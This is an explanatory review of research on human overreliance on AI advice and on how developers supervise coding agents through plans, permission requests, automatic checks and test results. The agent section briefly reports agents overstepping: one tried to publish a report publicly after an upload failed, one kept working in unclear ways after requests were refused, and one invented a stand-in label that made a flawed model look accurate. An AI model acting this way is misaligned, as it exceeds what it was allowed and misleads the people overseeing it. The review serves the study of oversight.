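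Forcing did not help everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the complete swap right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. For other people, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could be due to chance. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried the milder measure of leaving out part of the explanation. Their 474 participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though people who enjoy effortful thinking again gained more from the AI's explanations.

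### When deciding first backfires

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect in their study of students at risk of dropping out. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Those who made their own first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would otherwise have accepted half of the wrong predictions would have accepted about 61 percent. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

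Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's answer. Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement with Buçinca and colleagues. A student either graduates or drops out, so anyone who gets a case wrong alone will have the same answer as an AI that is also wrong, which will seem to confirm the mistake. With about ten ingredients to choose from, two independent mistakes are less likely to match. Someone who has noticed the rice on a plate can also see that the AI missed it, whereas a table of grades and tuition payments contains no such obvious sign of an error. The result also depends heavily on the particular cases, since the AI was wrong on only four of the 15.

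Asking participants how much they trusted the AI would not have revealed the problem, because deciding first had no overall effect on reported trust, and reported trust was only weakly correlated with agreement (0.25). Explanations slightly raised reported trust among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among those who saw the prediction immediately, so a finding about explanations in one arrangement may not hold in the other.

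Experts may react differently. In an earlier study that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they decided before seeing its advice. This helps when the AI is wrong but wastes good advice when the AI is better than they are.

There is also little evidence so far that asking people a question before they accept an answer helps. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about meals for diabetics. Everyone answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 received questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, but a useful effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. Before receiving any support, participants who saw a wrong AI answer abandoned 94 of the 203 correct answers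 they had given alone.

A compulsory step may work better if it makes people use the information that the decision depends on. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), operators received suggested trajectories from an unreliable AI. Those who had to interact with the measures of trajectory quality performed better than those who only looked at the suggestions, though they had a worse experience. For the invoices, this would mean asking the manager to click on the rate that applies, so that she has to find it. If the system only asks "Are you sure?", she may soon learn to click through it. Approval prompts for agents carry the same risk.

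### Adapting to the user's trust

All these steps take time on every case, including the many where the person would have decided well anyway. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when someone's trust was unusually high or low. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 problems each. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

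These ratings predicted mistakes on the next problem. Doctors who had first given a different answer switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26 percent of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer. Those whose trust was above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. For example, it might support a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention symptoms that could point to something else. Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance as the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this sum by 9 to 38 percent, depending on the task and the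 AI. Counter-explanations reduced it by 19 to 36 percent when trust was high. Showing either kind all the time was less useful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

A ten-second pause after the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, delaying the advice for ten seconds with a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. Unlike the message, the pause gave people time to consider an answer they could see.

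The method also worked with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. When trust was low or high, final accuracy was 67.8 percent with the adaptive explanations and 58.4 percent without them. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and took each counter-explanation from an attempt that reached the other answer. Counter-explanations were therefore available only when the model's answers varied, which may make them more informative.

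Outside an experiment, a system doesn't receive a trust rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. The thresholds also don't account for whether the trust is deserved. A manager who rates an assistant 9 out of 10 may be right, and one who rates it 3 may have good reasons for doubt that she would dismiss after reading a fluent supporting explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system that models trust could manipulate its users.

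### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to AI systems giving recommendations at all. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you mention. Most systems that give explanations behave like Bluster, and in Miller's view cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation.

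Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, follows Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could fall into any of seven categories. The system narrows them to three without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then check melanoma the same way. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

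Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age or location, supported each price:

*weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is at this price / how common it is at other prices)*

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses are in a good location, but 20 percent of the others are. A good location is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight for "high" is the logarithm of 3, which is positive. A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one rarer among high-priced houses has a negative weight.

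One group saw the price the model predicted and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The model was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
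| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Only the evidence for the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Evidence for and against every price | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

People who saw the evidence for every price were much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They also estimated the likelihood of each price more accurately, and took no longer than the others. Simply hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong.

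With an AI that was wrong half the time, though, any design that makes people agree with it less has an advantage. If the rates in the table stayed the same and both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the full display would lead to fewer mistakes than the recommendation only if the model were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. For an assistant that gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, the recommendation would be better. Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, everything in the display favoured a medium price, but the true price was high. Every participant in that condition whose written reasons the researchers analysed chose medium.

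A later study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no gain in accuracy. It gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. It measured separately how well people could tell real themes from false ones and how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Recommendations did not make people better at telling the themes apart, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed, most of all when an explanation came with them. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this drop. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

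Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It would matter a great deal in a criminal investigation, where "yes" means identifying a suspect. It is less clearly a fault in the experiment, because people without AI were already reluctant to say yes and did no better overall.

Miller accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes effort. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that someone has time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise places it in fields such as medicine and law. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests building such systems from formal models of argument, so that people could contest each piece of evidence, but it is a research plan and does not test the idea.

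### Explanations and outcome feedback

Even a good explanation doesn't show whether answers with this kind of reason are usually right. Suppose the assistant judges 100 pairs of customer records and gets 80 right. It matches 60 by email address and gets 58 right, and 40 by name and phone number and gets 22 right. A manager who learns the outcomes but not the reasons knows only that one answer in five is wrong. If she sees only the reasons, both rules may look equally sensible. If she sees both, she can learn to trust the email matches and check the others.

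Julian Berger and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, their re-analysis of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two was better alone. In experiments with explanations but no outcome feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

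This fits the example, but it is weak evidence that feedback makes explanations work. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned which participants received it, so the comparison is a correlation between a study's design and its result. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback came from four studies, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. That is reassuring, but unrecorded differences could still explain the result.

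One of the four was the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and AI together did better than either alone, whether or not the AI gave explanations. So a positive result in an experiment with both feedback and explanations does not prove that the combination works better than feedback alone.

The re-analysis provides stronger evidence of how little researchers know. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, and averaged their performance across all of them. Someone who relied on the AI badly at first but well by the end would look mediocre. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded each decision in order. In these, people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

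Feedback can also strengthen a wrong idea. In *Don’t be Fooled* (2024), 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up faulty reasoning from it and knew less about how to do the task once the AI was gone. Telling them the outcome might not have helped, because learning that the advice was right would have seemed to confirm the explanation.

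### When outcomes arrive late or never

People learn most easily when feedback is prompt and accurate and they can see the features that predict success. Many jobs don't provide these conditions. A doctor may not hear what happened to a patient, and a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Feedback can also be lopsided. If an AI assistant sets prices, customers it overcharges will complain, but those it undercharges mostly won't, so a manager may conclude that it only ever errs by pricing too high.

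A designer can supply some of the missing knowledge by explaining where the system tends to fail. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that this helped people and an AI perform better together in a task with constantly changing conditions. The manager, for example, might be told that the assistant often misses discounts that appear in an appendix, so she would know which invoices to open. But somebody has to know the weakness first, and it may change with the next version of the model.

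Knowing that a system is weak may also keep people alert. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters knew in advance how good their AI was. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each application, checked the AI's claims, learned its weaknesses and outperformed those with the better one. Dell'Acqua does not recommend that companies buy worse AI. An honest account of a good system's faults might have some of the same effect.

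People can also practise on old cases with known answers. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* (2022) describes training in which users study examples of an AI's predictions, see which words influenced each prediction, and write down a rule such as "This AI is not good at predicting flowers" to consult later. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, studied a structured way for people to go back over an AI's decisions and look for faults.

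The manager could do something similar by drawing 30 invoices at random each month and checking every line against the contract. Random selection would catch undercharging as well as overcharging. But if 2 percent of invoices are wrong, she has about a 55 percent chance of finding no errors in a given month, and she could easily conclude that there are none. A set of past invoices that includes twenty known errors would teach her much faster what the assistant's mistakes look like, as long as she doesn't assume it makes errors as often as they appear in the set.

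## Supervising AI agents at work

An AI agent edits files, runs commands and sends messages itself, so it can do harm before anyone has checked its work, unlike a wrong price in an invoice that a manager has yet to send. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and finds that each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Few people follow every action, so they supervise the agent largely through its plans, requests and reports.

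Most of the research concerns software developers, who use agents heavily. Suppose a developer at the manager's company asks a coding agent to write a program that removes duplicate customer records every night. The program might have a fault, such as deleting a customer's unpaid invoices along with the duplicate record. But the agent might also do damage while writing the program, for example by testing it on the live customer database. The finished code would not show this, so a developer who reviewed every line could still miss it.

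### Agreeing on a plan

Many agents can present a plan before they start. For the nightly program, a good plan would give the matching rule, explain what happens to the deleted customers' invoices, and name the database the agent will test on. If the agent has misunderstood something, the developer can correct it in a sentence.

People seem to take plans seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take individual actions. Plans also cover the decisions that people tend to keep for themselves. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and about 20 percent of those about how to do it. (These figures are rough, because a language model identified the decisions from transcripts.)

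Misunderstandings are also the most common reason for stepping in later. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent said it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent mentioned risky or destructive commands.

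Developers can rely too much on a plan, however. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the same technology company. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do. But an agent that planned to test on a copy of a database may turn to the live one if the copy fails to load. Anthropic describes a real case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it.

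### Requests for permission

When an agent asks for permission to run a command, the developer can still prevent harm but may not learn much from the command alone. A useful explanation would add what the command will change, why the task requires it and whether the developer can undo it. For example, part of the explanation might read, "This deletes 312 rows from the live customer table, and the last backup is 19 hours old."

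For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a third have become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

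These self-reports may be generous. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but this alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

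The testers had less to lose than a developer working with real customer data, so they may have been unusually careless. But the fall during sessions fits older experiments on complacency, in which people stopped catching the failures of a machine that was usually right.

Anthropic used these results to support having an automatic check review Claude Code's actions, which is now the default on most plans. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. However, the published comparison does not include how often it blocks harmless commands, and a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous one. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People might do better if they saw only a few unusual requests, but the experiment did not test this.

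#### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, including reading secret files, using the internet and running destructive commands. They found that 64 percent often did so for at least one type. The rate was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67 percent among the others, which was not a clear difference. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Many developers could therefore check the nightly program thoroughly and never find out that the agent had run it on live data.

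Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey can't establish a cause, and quick approval may be sensible when an action is familiar and low-risk.

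Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven action types. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, a preview of what a command will change might also help. However, careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs.

#### What a refusal means

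Refusing an agent's request may not prevent everything the developer meant to prevent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. In the nightly program example, refusing a command that opens the live database could mean "find another command" or "stay away from that database". Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which they mean. The agent could also explain how it has interpreted a refusal before it continues.

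### Watching the agent work

With experience, people seem to approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, before the automatic check became the default. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

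This could mean that people learn when to step in, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have changed the settings to suit themselves. People who complete 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

A developer has to notice that something is wrong to interrupt an agent at the right moment. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched their agents closely. They glanced at the agent's log, or became suspicious when a task took unusually long. They also tended to assign small tasks, which left little to watch. In Salerno and colleagues' later survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, but 42.1 percent sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning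 because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. Those who read it may still be misled, since the stated reasoning can leave out what determined the agent's behaviour.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers who watch and interrupt agents may review permission requests less closely. This is a hypothesis for future research, not a result of their survey. If so, the trade-off may be reasonable for file edits, which a developer can easily reverse, but it would be a poor one for a command that deletes a database in a second.

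A progress report is most useful when it highlights departures from the plan. A developer may need only one line out of several hundred: "The copy of the database would not load, so I am about to use the live one." Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making important actions easier to find instead of just showing users more. A permanent record would also help after something goes wrong, and 57.9 percent of their respondents wanted one.

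### Reviewing the finished work

Eventually the agent reports that the program is finished and all tests pass. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Reading test results is much quicker than reading code, and it works if the tests cover everything that matters. But if none of the test customers had unpaid invoices, the tests can't show what the program does to customers who do.

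*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people catch errors that tests miss. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had an error that the tests did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

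Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden errors that had usable results. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| How far participants got with hidden errors | Cases |
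|---|---|
| Had a hidden error to find | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more errors by other routes.)

Nearly all participants checked something, but often not the right thing. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code. In five others, they produced evidence of the error but failed to recognise it. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed an error, participants rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

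Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the error, so the figures don't prove that slower reviewing would have helped.

Learning the outcomes may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were better at recognising errors in the second half, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Success also depended on the particular error, with rates ranging from 8 to 75 percent across tasks.

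Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

A final report could make such errors easier to find by stating what the tests left out. If it said "I tested 20 pairs of duplicates, and none had unpaid invoices", the developer would know to test a pair with unpaid invoices next. Dissanayake and colleagues propose this kind of highlighting for untested requirements, but their experiment did not include it.

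#### Why the agent's own verdict is not enough

Developers can also ask the agent whether its work is correct. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) analyzed ten experienced developers and found that those who relied most on the agent to check its own code spent the least time on their own command-line tests. The sample is too small to show that agent checks replace developers' own tests in general.

Developers who ask an agent whether a program works have reason to be wary of its answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference may approve a faulty program because the program resembles what the agent would write. Developers will learn more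 by asking which cases the agent did not test, since they can try those themselves.

### Expertise and delegation

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who know the subject are better at supervising an agent. They studied 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring process. They all used the same agent and thought aloud as they worked.

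The data did not record who had left, and the instructions made this clear. When told only to do the task, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information. It might, for example, label people as likely to leave if they worked long hours and had few meetings, and then use hours and meetings to predict that label. The model would look more than 90 percent accurate, but only because it had learned the agent's own rule.

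Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Participants rated their own experience and confidence in data science, and by that measure six of these 15 were experts and nine were novices. Four of the experts and seven of the novices submitted a flawed model. Expertise therefore gave little protection against this error, although the only two people who noticed or explicitly avoided it were experts.

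Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but understood their work less. The researchers rated how involved each person stayed, and involvement correlated negatively with completeness (−0.59) and positively with understanding (0.73). Two designers submitted everything the task required but answered none of the questions about their work correctly. One expert data scientist answered every question but completed only an eighth of the task.

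Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with better understanding scored 62 percent on validity and the others scored 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit may have exaggerated the conflict between finishing and understanding, since job applicants had several days for the same task. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

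Experts broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions more often than novices, but not all of them did. Three of the eight experts showed no understanding of their own work. One had handed the task to several agents and run out of time before reviewing the result. Seven of the 12 novices left more to the agent than they had said they would. People who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no more complete or valid.

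Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions gives a more favourable picture of experts who delegate. Users who seemed to be novices achieved "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those at intermediate level or above. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ma and colleagues' results, because a precise instruction can give an agent a lot to do while leaving it few important decisions.

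But "verified success" is a lenient measure. It requires evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation, which would not have exposed many of the hidden errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Language models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so clear instructions may have raised both ratings.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,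 training and authority.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is different from giving a complete account of how a model reached its output.

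Many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring count as high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be covered, but one that writes a program to remove duplicate customer records usually would not. Under the original Act, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring to as late as December 2027, so employers need to check the current timetable.

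The law can require an organisation to appoint a competent overseer, but ensuring that this person catches mistakes is much harder. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duties to conflict with the shortcuts developers use to save time. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since training about it reduced one type of error but not the other in Skitka's flight experiments.

### Ways to make supervision easier

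Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 percent mentioned reliability, 35 percent mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34 percent mentioned limits on the agent, and 19 percent mentioned being able to contain or undo its mistakes. The researchers made several proposals for designers and employers but have not yet tested them.

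The first proposal is that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting. This has the best indirect support, because developers intervene mainly over misunderstandings and often reject plans. It also takes little time. The agent should still report any later departure from the plan, or the developer will have approved a plan that the agent didn't follow.

They also want permissions to match the risk of each action, so that harmless actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. People would then have fewer requests to read, which should help if attention fades as requests accumulate. But it is difficult to decide which actions are harmless. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Salerno and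 colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than individual approval or automatic review. People had set most of their rules to "ask", and they approved most of the overreach when asked.

Another problem is that individual developers differ in how much autonomy they give agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of this variation, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1 percent. The researchers therefore recommend that teams agree on permissions.

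Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes people miss. If the developer can restore the customer database in ten minutes instead of two eight-hour days, he spends about a hundredth as much time fixing the same mistake. But nobody can unsend an email or take back leaked data, and someone has to notice a mistake before undoing it. If the father whose record was deleted calls two weeks later, restoring the old database would also erase two weeks of new orders. To avoid that, the agent would need to keep each deleted record separately, along with the reason for deleting it.

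The proposal that employers count supervision as work concerns time rather than design. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), based on a survey of 116 professional developers, likewise found that they readily delegated writing code but that the work around it remained.

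Suppose the nightly program would take the developer six hours to write. The agent writes it in 20 minutes, and he needs two hours to review it properly, so the company saves three hours and 40 minutes. But if his manager allows only one hour for the whole job, he has 40 minutes left for the review.

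## Explanation and trust at home

People get no training in how to use their heating, whereas a developer who supervises a coding agent has some training and reviews the agent's work as part of his job. At home, people deal with automation while they cook or put a child to bed, so they have little attention to spare for it, and no colleague checks what they do. Several people usually share a system that only one of them chose, and the others may be children, guests or frail relatives. Most mistakes cause little worse than a chilly evening, but a missed heart pill could be very serious.

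Findings from cockpits and factories may not carry over well to the home. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2016) point out that most research on trust in automation involved specialised tasks and highly trained people. Of the 127 studies in a review they cite, 31 concerned aids for identifying targets in combat, and only eight examined ageing. Their survey used short stories about everyday devices, such as a weather radio that sounds an alarm for a distant storm and a pacemaker that adjusts to its owner's activity. People's trust depended on a combination of what the device was for, how reliable it was, whether it only gave information or also acted, and whether they were military cadets, students or older adults.

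### A thermostat that learns

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. It builds a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people make. If its sensor detects no movement for about two hours, it switches to an "away" setting to avoid heating or cooling an empty house. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest. In ten of the households, someone also kept a diary for three weeks.

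The thermostat could register that someone had changed the temperature, but not why. One man turned it down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the thermostat treated this as a new routine. He said he felt he had lost control over it.

Because the thermostat did not explain its behaviour, people came up with their own theories. One man had often pressed a button to correct the thermostat when it switched to "away" while he was at home. When it later stopped switching to "away", he suspected that he had pressed the button too often. Months later, he decided that the device was in a bad place for detecting movement. Another man deleted some temporary changes from his schedule, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and assumed it was his fault.

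A third man was working at home when the house warmed to about 80°F because the thermostat had switched to "away". He turned the away function off, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for six hours in case that had not worked. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. He regretted turning the function off but did not turn it back on, because he expected it to wrongly switch to "away" again. Like the operators who switched to manual control in Lee and Moray's experiments, he could no longer see how often the automation would have been right.

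Most participants liked the Nest overall, mainly because of its display and phone controls. They were divided about its learning, which worked best for people with regular habits. Some adapted to it, including one man who erased a chaotic schedule and then made at most three changes a day so that the thermostat would have less to learn.

The participants were unusually capable users, and many were software developers. In 18 of the 19 households the main user was a man, and other people in the house often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat. Enthusiasts who had bought the device themselves could not work out what it was doing, so a guest probably couldn't either.

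Information about the past did help some of them. One participant saw in the thermostat's energy history that his air conditioner ran for ten or more hours a day. He raised the temperature by one degree, and the running time fell to six or seven hours. A blogger for Scientific American also found the short reasons her Nest showed for unusual days, such as "weather" or "away", useful even though they came after the event. But Yang and Newman's participants paid less attention to the history once their schedules settled, and they mostly wanted to understand the thermostat when something went wrong.

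Yang and Newman therefore doubt that people at home will study how a system works. They propose "incidental intelligibility", which means putting small pieces of explanation into things people already do. They also suggest letting people mark a change as an exception that the system should not learn from. For the visiting daughter, this could be a "just for today" button next to the temperature. Yang and Newman did not test either idea, and they note that people may not know at the time that a change is an exception.

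### A heating request that has no effect

A context-aware system acts unasked on what it senses about its surroundings, such as movement or the time of day, so people may want to know why it did something or why it did not do what they expected. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, compared explanations of both kinds. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then took a test of how well they understood it. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. "Why not" explanations were less effective, perhaps because people find it harder to reason about conditions that were absent. This was a controlled experiment, so it can't show whether people would read such explanations at home.

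Suppose the sales manager's father is staying with her in January. At 5:30 pm he turns the heating up from 18 to 21 degrees. Months ago, she set a rule that stops the heating from rising between 4 and 7 pm, when her electricity costs 40p per unit instead of 20p.

With a system that gives no explanation, the display accepts 21 degrees but the radiators stay cold. The father can't tell whether the heating is broken or he has pressed the wrong button, so he tries 25. Nothing happens until 7 pm, when the rule ends and the house starts to heat to 25. If the system also learns from people's settings, it may heat the house to 25 again the next day.

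A short explanation would prevent this. The display could read, "Waiting until 7 pm because electricity is expensive. Press to heat now." The father could see at a glance that nothing is broken, when the house will get warmer, and what to do if he is too cold to wait.

An explanation on request could also include who made the rule, when, and how much it saves. If warming the house takes three units of electricity, it costs £1.20 now and 60p after 7 pm. The father doesn't need these details to get warm, but his daughter might decide that saving 60p isn't worth an hour and a half of discomfort and change the rule.

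The short message works partly because it appears only when the system refuses a request. At two refusals a week and five seconds per message, the household spends about nine minutes a year reading them. If the system also explained each of 20 routine adjustments a day, reading everything would take about ten hours a year. People would soon stop reading and miss the messages about refusals.

Even a good message does not help someone who cannot read or understand it. If the father had dementia, the system should turn the rule off before the room became dangerously cold, and send the explanation to his daughter.

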